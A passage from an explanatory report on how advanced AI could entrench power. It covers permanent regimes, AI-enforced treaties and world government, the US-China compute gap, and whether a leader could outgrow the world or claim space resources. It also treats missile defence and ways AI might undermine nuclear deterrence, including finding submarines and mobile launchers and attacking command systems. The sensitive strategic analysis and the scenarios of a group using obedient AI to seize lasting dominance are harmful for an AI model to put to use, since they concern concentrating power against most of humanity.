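Whether the process makes a regime permanent depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. It then has a 35% chance of completing ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and is certain to lose power eventually. If the risk instead halves with each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill gives reasons to expect the risk to fall, including better forecasting and fewer disruptive inventions once most discoveries have been made, but nobody knows whether it would fall fast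 enough.

He estimates that uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as expected variance, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This personal judgement doesn't imply a one-in-three chance of permanent dictatorship, because he counts any event that predictably changes the distant future, even if no regime survives. For example, whether the United States or China came to dominate the world might matter for ever, even if the winner's government later changed completely.

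### Treaties and world government

States could also create lock-in by agreement, without a dictator. A promise to share power after an AI race is hard to rely on because the winner could break it. But MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their police and military AI to obey a treaty between them, so that neither government could order its forces to violate it. Such a treaty could prevent wars that both sides want to avoid, and it could have an expiry date.

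The treaty would require each country to verify the other's AI systems, which means understanding an AI's weights well enough to know what it would do. Nobody can do this reliably yet. Inspectors would also have to be sure that neither side had a hidden factory making robots outside the agreement, and the treaty would have to take effect before either side was strong enough to refuse it. If these problems could be solved, such a treaty would be the most appealing kind of lock-in, because both sides would have consented to it.

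A world government could arise with much less consent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the first project to build AGI might become one without planning to. The project's governing board would decide whom the AI obeyed. If an intelligence explosion then gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other actors, the board could disarm other countries or stop them from building comparable AI, and it could choose whether to share power.

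They think a private company is less likely than a government to end up in this position, since its own government could take it over first. Other countries might restrain a government project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. An alliance that contained the whole chip supply chain would be harder to restrain.

MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively recommend that a coalition of democracies run the AGI project under a temporary agreement, with a set date for renegotiating it. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began under an agreement of this kind. No Intelsat member could have gained control of the world by refusing to renegotiate, but a member of an AGI project might. The project would therefore need a stronger guarantee that the agreement will end on time, perhaps an expiry date built into the AI itself.

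The coalition would also exclude most of humanity. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the United States would probably never accept a global democracy, and that including everyone might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. They want outsiders to receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. It is hard to see how outsiders could enforce those assurances against a coalition already much stronger than they were.

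A balance of power could become permanent too. If defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, every state could keep what it had. MacAskill thinks this might happen if different groups settled distant star systems, but on Earth new weapons have eventually overcome every defensive advantage, including those of castles and trenches.

### Shaping later generations

A regime wouldn't need to watch its citizens if it could make sure they never wanted to rebel. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose designers could choose their preferences. With enough progress in biology, parents or governments might also choose some of a child's preferences. Existing people might alter their own minds, for example to make their faith or party loyalty unshakeable. Preferences would be especially hard to undo if whoever held them also wanted to keep them.

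This could happen in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. MacAskill worries that moral progress may work similarly. If parents and AI companies all gave the next generation the moral views of their own time, they could end that progress without intending to.

But those parents and companies would disagree, so they would pass on many different values. The danger is greater if a few companies train most AI systems, or if one government sets the rules for all of them. The danger also depends on whether designers can produce the preferences they want, and developers still can't make today's models follow their instructions reliably.

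### What has lasted so far

The institutions that have lasted longest either had little outside competition or changed a great deal. The Tokugawa government ruled Japan from the early seventeenth century until 1868 and kept it largely closed to the outside world. It fell 15 years after American warships arrived to demand trade. The US Constitution has lasted since 1789, through 27 amendments and a civil war. The Catholic Church is far older than either, but in 1965 it endorsed the religious freedom that nineteenth-century popes had condemned.

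How long a regime has lasted also depends on what counts as the same regime. For the same countries and years, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes where Geddes and colleagues count 487. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran's monarchy from 1925 to 1979 as one regime. Djuve and colleagues think the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953 each began a new one, because they changed who really held power. An AI could likewise keep every word of a constitution while people came to apply it in a completely different way.

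Some critics doubt that fixed rules could survive new circumstances. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson agrees with most of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* but disputes its treatment of lock-in. Hanson has long argued that large, complicated systems rot as they age. Each adaptation to past conditions makes the next change harder, until a newer system replaces the old one. His argument is strongest where there are competitors. If no one could replace a world government, rot might make life under it worse without bringing the government down.

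A voting rule that is reasonable when written could fail later. *AGI and World Government* proposes giving each country a fixed share of the votes, because if every person had one vote, a country could seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But populations change, so shares that were fair at first could become very unfair. An AI enforcing the constitution might then defeat the rule's purpose by applying the outdated shares. Otherwise it would have to decide for itself what the founders would have wanted, and its judgement would be locked in along with the constitution.

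This objection is serious for detailed rules meant to last a long time, but much weaker for a simple goal such as "keep this family in power", which would need little interpretation even centuries later. Some of the worst aims may therefore be among the easiest to lock in.

### Locking in good rules

Some people want to use the same technology to protect good rules permanently. A country might require all its military AI to refuse to help with a coup, or several countries might agree never to allow slavery. There are legal precedents, such as Germany's constitution, which forbids amendments that would abolish its protection of human dignity. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving such rules open to change can seem reckless, because a later fascist government might reverse them.

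The case against making rules permanent is that people have often been wrong about which rules were good. The US Constitution originally barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. If the clause had lacked an end date and an AI had enforced it, Congress could never have banned the trade. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026, warns of "baking in errors we can’t yet see". MacAskill also notes that a minimal set of moral rules could gradually lead to much broader lock-in.

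A narrower proposal is to protect only people's ability to change the rules, by guaranteeing elections, free debate and more than one centre of power. This would leave later generations free to correct most mistakes. But a majority could use that freedom to abolish elections, unless the guarantee were permanent. To make it permanent, people today would have to decide what counts as a fair election when voters may include digital minds. A guarantee that lapsed after 20 or 30 years unless people renewed it would be safer if they decided wrongly, but anyone who wanted to seize power could wait for the date it lapsed.

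## The American lead over China, and whether a lead in AI can grow into dominance

A regime that nobody at home could remove would still face foreign rivals with their own AI, unless its lead became too large for them to resist. Only the United States and China are close enough to the frontier to gain such a lead soon. The United States is ahead in models and computing power, but China leads in much of the industry needed to build the machines that AI designs.

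### The gap in late 2026

Chinese models are a little over half a year behind American ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average gap of about seven months from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. That figure uses public release dates, so ChinaTalk adds about two months for the time American companies hold back their best models before release.

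The American lead almost disappears in rankings based on which of two answers people prefer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the best American model led one such ranking by only 2.7% in March 2026. But someone reading a short answer may not notice a difference that decides whether a model can finish a long programming task.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, went to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Avi Parrack puts the ratio at nine to one in a summary on Forethought's *Our research* page. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compares only the top companies in each country and gets 16 to one, according to ChinaTalk. The American share of new computing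 power rose from just over 60% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which relays Epoch AI's data.

China can't yet make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, with chips that are three to four years behind. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and if it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

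China has therefore relied heavily on American chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power. The true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In January 2026 the United States began allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a million of them would increase the computing power China had at the end of 2025 by about half.

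China has the advantage in industry. It added more than 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, while the United States added 54, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Heffernan reports that China also leads in installing industrial robots. But American companies have far more money to spend on AI. Goldman Sachs projected that the largest would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

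### Why the leads may point in opposite directions

Computing power would matter most in an intelligence explosion, because it would determine how many AI researchers a country could run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees and argues that with ten times the computing power, the United States could employ ten times as many. Duplicated work would reduce the benefit. With λ at 0.75 in the research formula, nine times as many researchers would make progress about five times as fast.

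An industrial explosion would depend more on factories, electricity and robots, and China would start with more of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts models one or two years behind America's for about a decade but puts them into robots, drones and missile-targeting systems faster than the United States could. This could work well if AI improves steadily, but it would be a serious mistake if AI research accelerates sharply, because the same delay would then leave China much further behind.

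In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans often mistake Chinese resources for useful AI capabilities. Electricity seems to be an example, since spare power can't train a model without chips. But that electricity would become much more valuable if AI could design robots and factories that China was able to build.

### How a lead in time becomes a ratio

Suppose AI capability doubles every D months, and the follower takes the same path as the leader L months later. The leader has doubled its capability L/D times since it was where the follower is now, so it is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a four-month lead, the leader is 1.26 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

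| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 5 | 128 |
| 13 months | 2.1 | 20 | 8,192 |

If a lead stays the same length in months, the ratio between the leader's and the follower's capabilities stays constant as long as the doubling time does. The ratio grows only if progress accelerates. In Chan and colleagues' projection of accelerating software progress, a seven-month lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of about 3 before the acceleration and about 70 after nine doublings.

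Even that advantage might not last. If the leader ran into a limit, a follower still on the same path would reach it seven months later, and the ratio would fall back to one. The lead would give a country some months of great superiority, and lasting dominance would depend on what it did in that time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a toy model to show how acceleration magnifies an economic lead. An economy's size is E(t) = exp(t^n), and the leader is c units of time ahead on the same curve, which makes its economy exp((t + c)^n − t^n) times larger. If n is 1, growth is exponential, and a leader one unit ahead stays about 2.7 times larger. If n is 2, the same lead makes its economy exp(2t + 1) times larger, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. The units of time are arbitrary, so these figures are not a forecast.

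### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Many people who expect AI to decide the balance of power are thinking of weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect that the first country to automate AI research will pull ahead of its rivals, invent weapons and defences they lack, and become able to disable their forces with little loss to itself. That country would then have a decisive strategic advantage, if it could also overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons.

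In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson examines whether a country could reach the same position through economic growth, without attacking anyone. He leaves aside whether other states would use force to stop it.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and two countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots could do all work, as in an industrial explosion, a country could turn its output into more workers. Davidson models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k sets the pace. Growth speeds up as output rises, so the larger economy grows faster.

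Suppose one economy starts out twice as large as another. When the larger economy is 80% of the way to the point where the equation gives infinite output, it is six times as large as the other, and at 98% it is about 50 times as large. Real growth would meet physical limits before output became infinite, but the gap could become enormous first.

Trade makes the requirement stricter, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it by trading with each other. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already produce. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%. But Britain's example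 also counts against his argument, because other countries copied its machines and the United States had the larger economy by the end of the nineteenth century.

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a precedent that could be used against its own members. If 51 of 100 equally rich people could outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop half its economy from breaking away.

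Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks this effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends today's controls on chip exports to keep authoritarian states behind. A group that had seized power in a coup might also attempt it, since it could use obedient AI to block trade. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, and without that acceleration the argument fails.

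### What could keep the gap from growing

There is already good evidence that copying narrows gaps in AI. ChinaTalk reports IFP's estimate that America's advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The evidence behind this estimate is scarce, but the copying is clearly happening on a large scale. One campaign, which ChinaTalk attributes to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges with an American company's models. Chinese companies can also wait for training data and methods to become cheaper.

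A company that only copies can't overtake the one it copies from, and it needs access to that company's models. Anthropic says hiding its models' reasoning has cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways round this. If companies kept their best systems for their own use, there would be even less to copy.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, says that spying would become much harder once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets. That seems plausible for ideas that people now pass on in conversation. But a stolen copy of the AI would be far more valuable than any of those ideas.

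Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread capabilities further. Most Chinese developers release their best models this way, so a country without an AI industry can use models a little over half a year behind the frontier if it has enough chips. In September 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said its open-weight GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* notes that nobody had independently verified the result. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment found another leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, well behind the newest American models in cyberattack and defence.

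The supply of chips also limits how fast the leader can accelerate. New AI computing capacity worldwide doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster by taking a larger share of that capacity, but they can't do so indefinitely. Epoch AI thinks their growth may slow within a few years, since spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Electricity could become another limit in the United States, where data centres may use about 9% of the country's electricity by 2030.

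Both countries depend on trade. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. But American companies also need chips from Taiwan, and the most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. He thinks a government might accept a short-lived loss for permanent dominance, or avoid most of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually.

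Physical production is probably a greater obstacle. High-tech factories and power plants usually take one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. If automated factories doubled in number every two and a half years, a seven-month lead would mean only 18% more factories, which China's existing industrial advantage could easily outweigh. For the same lead to mean ten times as many factories, their number would have to double about every two months. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, so such speeds are physically possible for complicated self-copying systems. It is unknown whether an industrial economy could come close.

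The first robots might be outside the leading country. Davidson expects American AI companies to sell their services to factories abroad, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. A German factory following instructions from American AI would build its robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there too. Preventing this would mean stopping American companies from making very profitable sales.

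Diminishing returns also limit how much a lead helps. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it produces a 13-month lead, each doubling adds only about three months. Research could also slow down as good ideas run out. In the toy model, growth slows over time when n is one-half, and the ratio between leader and follower shrinks towards one.

If AI research accelerates, it is therefore plausible that the US will gain a large lead in software for some months. A lead across the whole economy is much less likely, because the US would need time to build things and China could copy American advances in the meantime.

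### Could a company do it?

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might get by automating research before its competitors and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital, which he values at about $400 trillion.

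No company could buy that much. Davidson instead supposes that a company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its robots and factories doubled in number every month, it would end with $512 trillion. He estimates that soon after human-level AI they would take about a year to double, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later raised his estimate of the plan's chances, because a software intelligence explosion might produce AI good enough to make physical production much faster.

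A company could coordinate its trade and keep its technology secret more easily than a country could. But its government would have strong security reasons to intervene long before the company owned half the world's industry. Davidson considers success possible but unlikely.

### Claiming resources first

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources that nobody else had claimed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might buy up mineral deposits and the best sites for power plants, file more patents than anyone has before, or build solar farms on the high seas. On Earth, other governments could ignore the patents or seize the property.

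Space has far more resources than Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest could build an economy much larger than any on the planet. Davidson imagines a country that reaches 90% of world output and then runs out of new technology to discover. Its rivals would gradually catch up by copying its technology, but if it had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, they would stay far behind even after copying everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and still benefits from that land.

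It is less clear that the leader could take more than its share of resources in space. A country with 60% of world output might launch 60% of the missions. But if mining robots in space could double their number every month, a one-year head start would give the leader 4,096 times as many robots. The United States might also control access to space. Forethought suggests that SpaceX could give it about 99% of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is in service.

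In work that Forethought summarises, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse consider how a leader could keep rivals out of space by occupying scarce places, such as the best orbits and sites on the Moon, or by shooting down their rockets at launch. They personally judge that growth in space has about an 85% chance of giving the first mover a large lead from which others could recover, and about a 5% chance of giving it a decisive strategic advantage.

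The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory in space, but governments disagree about whether a company may own what it mines there. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that clearer rules would help because other countries are more likely to resist a claim while they still can if it is obviously illegal.

### Who would hold power inside the leading country

A country could dominate the world while most of its citizens lost influence. Most people now live mainly on wages, but if AI and robots did nearly all work, most income would go to the owners of chips, factories and land. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that this wealth is already much less evenly distributed than income, and people without it could no longer catch up by working hard.

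Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income, and the poorer half of its population earns 30% of the wages and owns 3% of the capital. That half receives about 19% of all income. If wages fell to 10% of income and nothing else changed, it would receive about 6%. But if the economy had also grown tenfold, the poorer half would be about three times as rich as before. People could therefore become much better off while losing most of their economic power.

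People might lose political power too. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. A government may have good reasons to replace its clerks with AI, and a company may have good reasons to replace its managers. After enough such decisions, people could have little influence left, even without a coup or an AI rebellion.

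Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the comparison between AI and oil revenue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Oil-rich governments often neglect schools and suppress opposition, and governments that depend on AI revenue might do the same. Strikes would also lose their force, since employers could manage without the strikers.

Economists have reasons to doubt that wages would shrink so far. When machines make one thing very cheaply, people tend to spend a larger share of their money on other things. Farming, for example, became so productive that it shrank to less than 1% of American output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have shown that labour's share of income could therefore hold up even as machines take over more tasks, as long as some essential tasks still need people. This is a good argument about partial automation, but it would not apply if machines could do everything,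 as Davidson's model of growth assumes.

Some people would also keep jobs that AI could do better, because chips would be scarce and more valuable in other uses. But as chips became cheaper, employers would have less reason to pay a person more than it cost to run an AI that did the same work.

Governments could also tax the owners of AI or give every citizen a share in it. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. Pensioners in many democracies don't work, yet politicians compete for their votes. These examples are probably the best objection to Drago and Laine, because they show that people can keep political influence without working. But governments that compete for pensioners' votes still depend on other citizens to pay taxes and staff the police, so the pensioner example doesn't show that votes would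 be enough to keep that influence once a government needed nobody's work.

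## Missile defence and the nuclear deterrent

A country with much better AI or a much larger economy would still have to fear a rival's nuclear weapons. A state has second-strike capability if it can absorb a first attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Even one warhead exploding over a major American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). When two states both have this capability, neither gains by attacking first, and each can afford to wait in a crisis because its weapons will survive. AI might end this mutual deterrence by helping one side destroy the other's weapons before launch or shoot them down afterwards.

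For the same reason, a missile defence can look like preparation for an attack. A defence too small to stop 1,000 warheads might stop the 50 that survive a surprise attack, so it is most useful to the side that strikes first. Its owner may want it only for protection, but a rival has to plan for what it could do. To address this problem, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to keep only limited defences against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. As the American Physical Society points out, a missile defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but it affects the arms race immediately.

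### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The first stage of the programme, now called Golden Dome, is more limited. Its head, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon would start by connecting systems it mostly already owns, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 these should protect against a small attack by a country such as North Korea, or a "decapitation" strike meant to kill American leaders before they can respond. A second stage, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and new sensors and communications.

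Protecting a country's leaders against a decapitation strike could strengthen mutual deterrence, because an opponent gains less from attacking leaders who will survive long enough to order retaliation. But missile defence covering the whole country would weaken mutual deterrence by threatening the opponent's own ability to retaliate.

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. They are designed to hit warheads coasting through space. Trump's order also called for interceptors on satellites, which would hit a missile during its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning. The missile is then bright and easy to see, and hasn't yet released its warheads or decoys.

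Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of them are always out of reach of any given missile. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, designed its own system to estimate what Trump's order would require. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*, this system would need 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles at once with two shots each. Only 20 interceptors have to be within reach, so the country must buy 390 satellites for each one in position. Air resistance also brings the satellites down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

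*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) found that the number of satellites a defender needs depends heavily on how long the target missile burns. An interceptor with half as much time can travel about half as far, so it covers about a quarter of the area, and the defender needs about four times as many satellites. A rival could therefore weaken the defence by building missiles that burn faster.

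### What it would cost

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion through 2035. The CBO estimated in May 2026 that a system with the abilities Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Leaving out the space-based interceptors lowers the CBO's estimate to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). Even the full system could not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

The two main estimates describe different systems. Guetlein says the CBO isn't pricing what he is building, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its design. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, noted that the CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The administration probably isn't building what the order described, as Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute concludes in Washington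 Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026). Guetlein has also said of the space-based interceptors, "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production" (MeriTalk, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*).

Cheaper rockets would help little, because launches make up less than 5% of the cost of the CBO's space layer. AI might make satellites cheaper, which would help much more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence. He suggests that after an industrial explosion "robot factories could churn out thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile".

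But a rival could use robots to build missiles. In the CBO's design, each additional missile the shield must engage at once requires 780 more satellites, which cost about $17 billion at $22 million each. If the missile costs $200 million, the defender spends about 86 times as much as the attacker. That ratio wouldn't change if robots cut the cost of satellites and missiles by the same proportion. Aschenbrenner's scenario therefore requires an industrial lead large enough to overcome the cost disadvantage, and the United States doesn't start with one over China.

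### The test record

Since 1999 the existing ground-based interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of about 20 tests. In March 2019 two of them intercepted a realistic ICBM target, according to Defense News' *US agency forecasts cost for missile defense plans over next decade*. Lockheed Martin's replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, passed two further development tests in 2026 after motor problems delayed it by 18 months, according to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026).

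Golden Dome's tests have so far used easier targets. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the system had destroyed every target in its first milestone test, but these were drones and cruise missiles, which are much slower than ICBM warheads. NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026) adds that Hegseth had moved to limit the Pentagon office that independently tests weapons.

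Twelve companies passed ground tests of parts for space-based interceptors by August, and flight tests should begin in 2027. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon later dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the contest to write the satellites' control software because they had performed poorly in the first stage. Nobody has yet shown that such an interceptor can hit a missile from orbit.

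The American Physical Society concluded that more than 65 years of work and about $400 billion have not produced a system proven effective against realistic ICBM threats. It expects American missile defences to remain weak for another 15 years, even against one to ten North Korean missiles without multiple or manoeuvring warheads. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the study's first edition, according to Breaking Defense (2022). The physicists' account of present systems is convincing, but their forecast would be much less reliable if AI compressed decades of engineering into those 15 years.

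### How many warheads get through

Suppose an opponent launches 1,000 warheads and the defender fires two interceptors at each. If every interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, independently of the others, a warhead has a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, chance of getting past both. The defender would use 2,000 interceptors, and an average of ten warheads would get through. The chance that none gets through is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

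This is already far better than any real system, and small changes make the result much worse. The table assumes the defender has 2,000 interceptors and spreads them as evenly as possible.

| Attack | Warheads expected to arrive |
|---|---|
| 1,000 warheads | 10 |
| 1,000 warheads, but each interceptor hits only 55% of the time | about 200 |
| 1,000 warheads, each with nine perfect decoys | 820 |
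| 1,000 warheads, with a 5% chance that a shared flaw disables the whole shield | 60 on average |
| 2,000 warheads | 200 |
| 3,000 warheads | 1,200 |
| 100 warheads, after a first strike destroyed the other 900 | 1, using only 200 interceptors |

With decoys, the defender faces 10,000 objects and can fire at only 2,000 of them. About 200 of those will be real warheads, and the interceptors will destroy 180. The defender would need 20,000 interceptors to bring the expected number of warheads that get through back down to ten.

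AI might help tell warheads from decoys, but physics limits how much. A light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in space because there is no air to slow the balloon. An attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. AI can find patterns in sensor data that people miss, but only if the sensors recorded a difference. The atmosphere eventually slows the balloons, but by then the warhead is less than a minute from its target.

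The shared flaw is dangerous because buying more interceptors doesn't protect against it. In 19 cases out of 20 the shield works and about ten of the 1,000 warheads arrive, but in the other case all of them do. The flaw could be a software error or a successful cyberattack, and nobody could rule it out by testing interceptors one at a time.

A rival might fear a shield that can't stop its full arsenal, as the last row shows. The 2,000 interceptors that would let ten warheads through in a full attack would probably stop nearly all the warheads the rival had left after a successful first strike against it.

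An attacker can also bypass missile defences. The American Physical Society lists nuclear-armed cruise missiles, underwater drones and short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast as ways to do this. AI would have to help the defender against all of these, because an attacker needs only one that works.

### Finding submarines

AI might instead help to destroy nuclear weapons before launch. Submarines are the hardest target because seawater quickly absorbs light and radio waves, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in five million square kilometres of ocean, and an underwater sensor can reliably detect it within ten kilometres. Each sensor covers about 314 square kilometres, so the searcher needs almost 16,000 of them.

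An industrial explosion could make 16,000 sensors affordable, and AI could pick out a submarine's faint engine noise from the sounds of whales and cargo ships. But making the submarines quiet enough to halve the detection range would quadruple the number of sensors needed. Their owner could also destroy sensors, release cheap drones that sound like submarines, or keep the submarines near home in waters its own forces protect.

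The searcher also has to find nearly every submarine at the same time. If it has an independent 95% chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines, it has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. At 99% each, the chance rises to 90%. A single missed submarine could carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani focus on the near-certainty of success that a government would need before attempting a disarming strike. They doubt that AI will provide it, partly because no government could fully rehearse such a strike. This is a strong reason to think cautious leaders would not attack deliberately. It is weaker if those leaders believe they are about to be attacked, since even an unreliable first strike might then seem better than waiting.

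### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia, China and North Korea also carry missiles on trucks. These are easier to find than submarines because satellites can photograph roads, and can use radar to see through clouds and at night. AI can search far more images than human analysts can. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons had already made nuclear forces much easier to destroy.

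A picture soon goes out of date, though. In the half hour or so that an ICBM takes to arrive, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could travel up to 30 kilometres in any direction, which puts it somewhere in an area of up to 2,800 square kilometres. The attacker would have to follow the truck continuously and redirect the weapon in flight, or attack from much closer.

A country can protect its truck-mounted missiles with tunnels, camouflage, radar jammers and inflatable decoys. During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew many missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers but could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Satellites have improved greatly since then, and large constellations could make it much harder to hide launchers in the open. Small countries with few roads and few launchers are probably the most vulnerable.

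AI can also help the side that is hiding its weapons. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that militaries could use AI to deceive an enemy's sensors as well as to improve their own. Amadori and colleagues report that a RAND paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd considers "fog-of-war machines" that would make battlefield information untrustworthy. If such machines work, better AI on both sides may leave each side less certain where the other's weapons are.

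### Attacking command systems

An attacker might prevent anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. AI could find flaws in communications software, imitate a commander's voice or help locate leaders. This would be cheaper than hunting submarines. Some people who expect one country to dominate through AI think cyberattacks could completely disable retaliation.

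For decades, nuclear powers have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry handwritten letters from the prime minister that tell their commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. Russia's Perimeter system can pass on launch orders if an attack kills the leadership. Governments can also keep critical equipment off outside networks and maintain several independent ways to send an order.

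The attacker would not know whether it had disabled all of these until retaliation failed to come. But the countermeasures also raise the risk of a launch by mistake, because they allow more people or machines to order one without the leader.

### Could several partial methods be enough?

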